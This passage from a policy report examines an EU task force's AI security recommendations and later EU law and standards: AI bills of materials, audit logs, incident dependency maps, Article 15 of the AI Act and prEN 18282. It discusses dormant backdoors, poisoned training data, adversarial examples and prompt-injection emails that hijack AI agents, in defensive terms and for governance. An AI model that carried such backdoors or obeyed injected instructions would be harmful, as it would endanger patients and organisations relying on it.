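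In practice, most of these inventories lack detail. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Each model had more than 100 downloads, so people were using them. The required fields, which mostly identify the model, were always complete. Fields for limitations, responsible use and other information specific to AI were often weak or empty. The tool could only collect what publishers had disclosed, so these gaps reflect poor documentation more than problems with the format.

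A complete inventory could still be wrong. *ES-Trace* (2026) notes that most generators copy from the publisher's own description of the model, and that such documents rarely contain verifiable evidence of security. Some newer systems create the record during training instead. Erfan and colleagues describe one, AIBoMGen, that captures the datasets, the computing environment and their fingerprints, then signs the result, which makes it much harder to invent a training history afterwards.

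Some members of the task force considered the test records disproportionate and intrusive, and worried about compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A bill of materials can avoid part of this problem. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends binding the bill of materials to a dataset cryptographically without including the data. An auditor could then confirm which scans the supplier used without the scans leaving the clinics.

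Logs of a running system are harder to reconcile with privacy, since the hospital's would contain patients' scans. As a compromise, the task force would require in-depth logging only for life-critical uses, including surgical robots, automated aeroplanes and, less obviously, facial recognition for surveillance. For other uses, an organisation would first consider how much data it would have to log, so that the cost does not favour large companies over small ones. The task force also wants running logs deleted once they are no longer strictly necessary. This protects patients, but a backdoor can lie dormant for months, so the evidence may be gone by the time it is activated.

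### Auditing a failure

In recommendation 16, the task force wants models to be "fully auditable" at the point of failure, with the information available to courts and other investigators. The more realistic way to do this is to preserve enough information to reconstruct what happened. Auditability could also mean explaining why the network gave a particular answer, but that is often impossible.

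Suppose the hospital's tool marks a scan as routine and the patient turns out to have a bleed in the brain. Investigators rerun the stored version of the model on the exact image it received. If the answer differs from the one in the log, someone may have tampered with the model or the log, or the software may be partly random. If the answer is the same, they compare the image with the scanner's original, because a difference would suggest an adversarial example. If the images match, they examine the training data and where it came from. They may never reach a firm conclusion, since an ordinary mistake and a well-hidden backdoor can look alike.

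Some members doubted that full auditability was feasible or affordable, but the task force softened the recommendation only by "suggesting" it. Lighter audits for non-critical uses would be a natural compromise, but the task force proposed only lighter logging for them.

Audits also create a security problem. Outsiders can check a system for bias more easily if its owner publishes the model and data, but attackers can use the same material. Software that helps US courts decide on bail, Comiter's example, needs to be both fair and secure. He suggests letting a trusted third party inspect such systems privately, and the task force adopted the idea. But the auditor then becomes a target itself, and the public has to rely on its findings without seeing the evidence. This reliance counts as trust under Taddeo's definition, and the task force advises against placing trust in AI.

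### How much to publish

Recommendation 6 raises the same conflict for research. The task force wants "appropriate limitations" on publishing algorithms and model parameters. Pupillo and colleagues say any limits need extreme caution, because openness lets other researchers find flaws and biased data. They mostly discuss delaying publication while someone assesses the risks. In conventional security, a researcher who finds a flaw often keeps it secret until the manufacturer has a patch. For many attacks on AI, the flaw is already public and no patch exists, so it is unclear what researchers would be waiting for.

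The task force also reports a different view, from a RAND commentary on military research, that secrecy should cover what a technology is for. A hospital could apply this by using a published method while keeping its own model and settings private.

Secrecy makes some attacks harder, but attackers can often work from a model's answers alone. It also shuts out the people who test defences. Defensive distillation had been published, so Carlini and Wagner could show that it fails. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for the weights and data of a deployed critical system than for research in general. If those are kept secret, third-party audits could replace some of the lost scrutiny.

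### The incident plan and the map

Recommendation 17 consists of a plan for responding to attacks and a map showing how the compromise of one system, model or dataset affects others. Both come from Comiter, who wants the map ready in advance so that nobody has to work out the connections during an emergency. The plan needs people as well as software. Comiter points out that Facebook's algorithms removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million uploads of the video of the 2019 New Zealand mosque shootings, leaving 300,000 for other methods.

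Suppose the hospital's supplier also sells a fracture detector trained on the same scans, and a neighbouring hospital runs an identical copy of the triage tool. What the map shows depends on the attack:

- If someone altered the model file on the hospital's server, only that hospital's tool is affected.
- If someone poisoned the shared scans, both products are suspect at every hospital that uses them.
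- If someone found an adversarial example, it will also fool the neighbour's copy, and may fool the fracture detector because models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes.

Sharing a supplier has advantages as well, because a specialist can afford better security than each hospital could alone.

The hospital can map only the dependencies it can see. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) used public documents to trace the ancestry of 15 families of AI models by hand. They found 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps removed from the finished model. One family, OLMo 3, had 1,357. Faults can spread through these dependencies. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 was accidentally trained on false statements generated by Claude 3, and repeated them. No hospital could do this tracing for itself, and Hong and colleagues want model providers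 to document their own models' ancestry. Even then, each map would trace a model back to its sources. An incident team that starts from a bad source needs to find everything built on it, so someone would have to combine the maps of many models.

Suppliers also need a way to warn their customers. *CoEvolution* (Makris, Fournaris and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each model a security credential that the issuer can update or revoke. If the supplier discovered the poisoned scans, it could revoke the credentials of both products, and every hospital that checked them would see that they had been revoked.

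The hospital's own plan should name someone who can switch the tool off at any hour, and it should describe how radiologists will order the queue without it. Staff should save the model, logs and recent scans before anyone retrains the model, so that investigators can examine them. Radiologists then have to recheck the scans that the poisoned version handled. If the tool handles 200 scans a day and the logs show that the poisoned version ran for 30 days, they have 6,000 scans to review, which takes 500 hours at five minutes each. If the logs don't show when the problem began and the tool has run for two years, the review takes about 12,000 hours.

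## What did it ask of ENISA, standards bodies and lawmakers, and what has the EU done since?

A hospital cannot easily check how its supplier tested a model or whether it kept honest training records. The task force wanted public bodies to do part of this checking through certification, purchasing rules, regulators and technical standards. The EU has since legislated on much of this, but in December 2026 the AI Act's security rules for high-risk systems still did not apply, and the European standard meant to explain them was a draft.

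### What the task force proposed

In Recommendation 5, Pupillo and colleagues ask ENISA to coordinate the certification of AI cybersecurity. Assessors would examine a product, service or process before deployment and throughout its life. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 had already provided part of the legal basis by making ENISA a permanent agency and creating a system of voluntary EU security certificates. Pupillo and colleagues observed that, because the certificates were voluntary, their importance would depend on the market, but they did not settle whether certificates for AI should be compulsory.

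Recommendation 2 concerns public buyers. In their April 2021 commentary, Pupillo and colleagues asked governments to "incorporate an assessment" of AI security requirements into procurement. By May they had strengthened this to "enforcing and testing" the requirements, and in certain critical sectors suppliers would have to follow ethical and safety principles to sell at all. The task force hoped this would get company boards talking about AI safety, since boards pay attention to the conditions for winning large contracts.

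The task force also warned that an AI law would achieve little without well-funded, expert regulators. It cited the GDPR, under which national data protection authorities had imposed millions of euros in fines, but some did not have enough staff or money for their new workload. When regulators are underfunded, citizens may lose faith in enforcement and companies may take the law less seriously. Even a well-funded regulator can't monitor every AI system in every firm, so the task force also wanted outside auditors and better internal governance.

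Pupillo and colleagues also thought lawmakers revising the NIS Directive, which sets security duties for essential services, could have mapped where those services use AI, but they did not make this a separate recommendation. With such a map, a government could order some services to disconnect from a compromised technology in a crisis. This would extend the hospital's map of dependencies to a whole country. The revised directive, NIS2, became law in 2022 without the mapping.

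Microsoft's team wrote the section on standards. The standards most relevant to security, in its view, cover four things:

- Governance: who is responsible, and how much risk the organisation accepts.
- Risk assessment: which threats matter, and which controls deal with them.
- Implementation: how developers apply the requirements in their daily work.
- Evaluation: how to measure robustness and resilience.

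The team acknowledged that standard evaluation metrics were largely still under development. This is a serious gap because, without a metric, an assessor can check that a company ran a test but not whether the result was good enough. The team also suggested that policymakers consider voluntary standards instead of regulation, except for sensitive uses and areas where AI policy had matured. Microsoft sells AI, so it had a commercial interest in light rules. The argument still has some merit because attack methods change faster than legislation, but careless suppliers are the least likely to adopt a voluntary standard.

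### From the draft law to the AI Act

Pupillo and colleagues published their commentary on 21 April 2021, the day the European Commission proposed the AI Act. They called the draft's requirements a fundamental step forward, but wrote that the draft "could more clearly state" the additional steps needed to secure AI systems. They mostly meant the change logs, pedigrees and test records in recommendation 15.

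The final Act is clearer about attacks. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, originally listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. The 2024 text adds model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components that a developer then builds on, and confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data. The original required measures to "prevent and control" attacks, and the final text also requires measures to detect, respond to and resolve them. Much of this wording appeared in the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023.

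Model poisoning is an important addition because it covers backdoors inherited from someone else's model. But Article 15 requires the measures only "where appropriate", and only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of these systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure, AI used in robot-assisted surgery, and software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers.

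| Subject | Task force's proposal | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Detect them and activate a fallback plan | Article 15: measures against the named attacks, and resilience to faults, possibly through backup plans |
| Risk | Run a suitability test before adoption | Article 9: manage risk throughout the system's life, with no duty to consider a simpler alternative to AI |
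| Records | Keep change logs, pedigrees and test records | Articles 11 and 12: technical documentation, including the origin of training data, and automatic event logs |
| Outside checks | Certification coordinated by ENISA | Article 43: providers assess most of the listed uses themselves |
| Regulators | Enough money and expertise | Article 70: member states must provide adequate staff and funds |
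| Public buyers | Test security as part of procurement | No such test, although public authorities may not use a system that should be in the EU database and isn't |

The biggest difference is who checks the systems. A company that sells recruitment software can assess its own compliance and declare the result. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may do the same only if it has followed harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. AI in a product that already needs outside assessment goes through that product's usual procedure. The hospital's scan-sorting tool would probably follow that procedure because it is medical software. ENISA does not approve the system in any of these cases.

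Public buyers can write stricter terms into their contracts. The Commission has supported model clauses for buying AI that include security requirements, but buyers don't have to use them. A clause helps only if the buyer can test whether the supplier has met it, and few hospitals could do that.

The table does not show that the task force influenced the law. The draft law already required risk management, logging and documentation before the task force published its recommendations, so those requirements cannot have come from the final report. Earlier discussions could have reached the drafters, since eight EU institutions belonged to the task force. But the task force could just as easily have taken the ideas from the Commission, whose February 2020 White Paper on AI had already listed record-keeping, robustness and human oversight as possible requirements. The longer list of attacks did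 come after the report, but those attacks were standard material in surveys of the field, including ENISA's own from 2020.

### The delay and the missing standards

High-risk systems were due to come under the Act in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed both dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, which probably include the hospital's tool, apply from 2 August 2028.

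In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers wrote that complying with the AI Act was harder than expected because standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies the Act depends on. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. That could spare a medical supplier from proving the same thing twice, provided someone checks that the older safety law covers attacks on the model.

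A provider that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. The rest were still in development.

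The draft standard that matters most for Article 15 is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. It went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Publication is listed for 12 January 2027, but that date may slip, given the delays so far.

Under the draft, a provider assesses the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then selects measures. The draft sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each attack named in Article 15. Separate sections cover testing for poisoning, adversarial examples and leaks of confidential data, and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Providers must also address how much the attacker is assumed to know. This improves on the wording of recommendation 4.

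CEN-CENELEC also say the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. An exception like this is unavoidable while defences are so immature, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. The draft also leaves out conventional security, so a provider could follow the whole draft and still lose its model through a badly protected server.

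ETSI, Europe's standards body for telecommunications, already has a more general standard. It published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025, building on a British government code of practice, and has since turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard's 13 principles cover the stages from design to the disposal of old models and data, and several resemble the task force's advice to keep track of assets, document data and models, secure the supply chain and monitor behaviour after release. Developers can use it now for systems of any risk level, but it is not one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, so a system that follows it is not presumed to meet Article 15.

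### ENISA and the regulators

ENISA has produced guidance on AI but has not become the body that certifies it. In June 2023 it published a framework of good practice with three layers. The bottom layer covers ordinary security for the computers and networks that host AI, the middle one covers threats specific to AI, and the top one adds advice for sectors such as health or energy. The hospital would need all three, since a stolen password, a poisoned dataset and an unsafe clinical routine call for different precautions.

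For the same project, ENISA surveyed national authorities and found them poorly prepared to deal with AI security. The AI Act later required member states to give their authorities enough money, and staff who understand both AI and cybersecurity. Three years after the survey, the amending regulation still listed delays in setting up national governance among the reasons for change. The task force's 2021 warning about regulators has therefore held up well, although it was about authorities lacking resources, and part of the problem in 2026 was that member states had been slow to set up authorities at all.

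The amendment makes two changes in response. A notified body's authorisation must now specify which types of AI system it may assess, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. This should prevent a specialist in medical images from certifying a voice recogniser. The amendment also strengthens enforcement at EU level. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the providers. A provider that stays in breach can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

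Many other companies build on these general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable ones have had to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models from theft and tampering. Standards for this are also missing, and as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any. The Commission pointed providers to a code of practice instead, but following it gives them no presumption of compliance.

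ENISA's largest new job comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital parts. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours. Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026) describes how these warnings go through a single platform run by ENISA. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) presents the new duties as part of a wider tightening of product security. The Act's main requirements take effect in December 2027.

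A high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the protection Article 15 requires. It must still meet the accuracy and robustness parts separately. This spares manufacturers a second security assessment, but it won't help the hospital's supplier, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

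It also fits machine learning poorly. Where their risk assessment makes it relevant, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Researchers can find adversarial examples for almost any image classifier, so a strict reading would keep most classifiers off the market. A looser reading, which counts only attacks that are practical where the product is used, seems more likely. The reporting deadline is also hard to apply, because the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, and some attacks on AI may never have one.

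Under the AI Act, a high-risk system with a Cybersecurity Act certificate is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The 2021 draft already contained this rule. But by the start of 2026 the EU had adopted only one scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, for conventional products such as chips and smart cards, and none for AI. That January the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act, with a default limit of 12 months for drafting each new scheme. Faster drafting alone won't produce a good AI certificate, because assessors would still need to know what to measure.

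### How robust is robust enough?

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity without giving a number. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck argue that its terms also don't match how researchers use them. In machine learning research, "robustness" covers resistance to both accidents, such as a dirty lens, and deliberate attacks, while the Act puts accidents under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. A model that misreads a stop sign with tape on it has the same weakness whether the tape blew there or someone stuck it on, but a provider might have to show compliance under both headings.

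The missing number is the bigger problem. Suppose one supplier tests a road-sign classifier against changes of 1 brightness step out of 255 and reports 95% accuracy, while another tests its classifier against changes of up to 8 steps and reports 74%. The second classifier may well be more robust, but it looks worse. A standard can fix this by specifying the attack, its permitted strength, what the attacker knows and the highest failure rate that passes. It shouldn't require perfect robustness, for the reason Hornischer gives.

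A pass mark of this kind is testable. Say the chosen attack must succeed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If testers run it on 299 randomly chosen inputs and it fails every time, they can be about 95% confident that the system passes, because a system with a true rate of 1% or more would get through all 299 tests at most 5% of the time:

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$$

The result holds only for that attack at that strength, and the system could still fail against a better one. Testing has to be repeated when new attacks appear, and prEN 18282 includes a section on the life-cycle events that trigger testing. But its section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which suggests that providers will mostly have to set the pass thresholds themselves.

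AI agents make matters worse. An agent that meets the 1% standard sounds safe, but an attacker may be able to send it 300 emails, each with hidden instructions. If each has an independent 1% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A standard for agents should therefore limit the harm a successful attack can do, as well as how often attacks succeed. It could require a person to approve before the agent deletes files or sends data outside the organisation, and testers could try to bypass this approval step with the agent connected to its real tools.

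Article 15 does not mention prompt injection. It can probably be interpreted broadly enough to cover it, since prompt injection could count as an input designed to cause a mistake and the article's list of attacks is open-ended. The section on generative AI in CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 takes up about a page, compared with roughly eleven for the attacks listed in Article 15.

The Future Society, a policy institute, argued in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025) that the AI Act covers agents even though its drafters did not have them in mind. That is true of the Act as a whole, but Article 15 applies only if the agent's intended use is high-risk. This includes an agent that screens job applicants but probably not a general office assistant with access to a company's email, files and payment system, although an attacker who hijacked the assistant could do more damage. Technical standards cannot close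 that gap, because they describe how to meet a legal duty and cannot extend it to systems the law leaves out.
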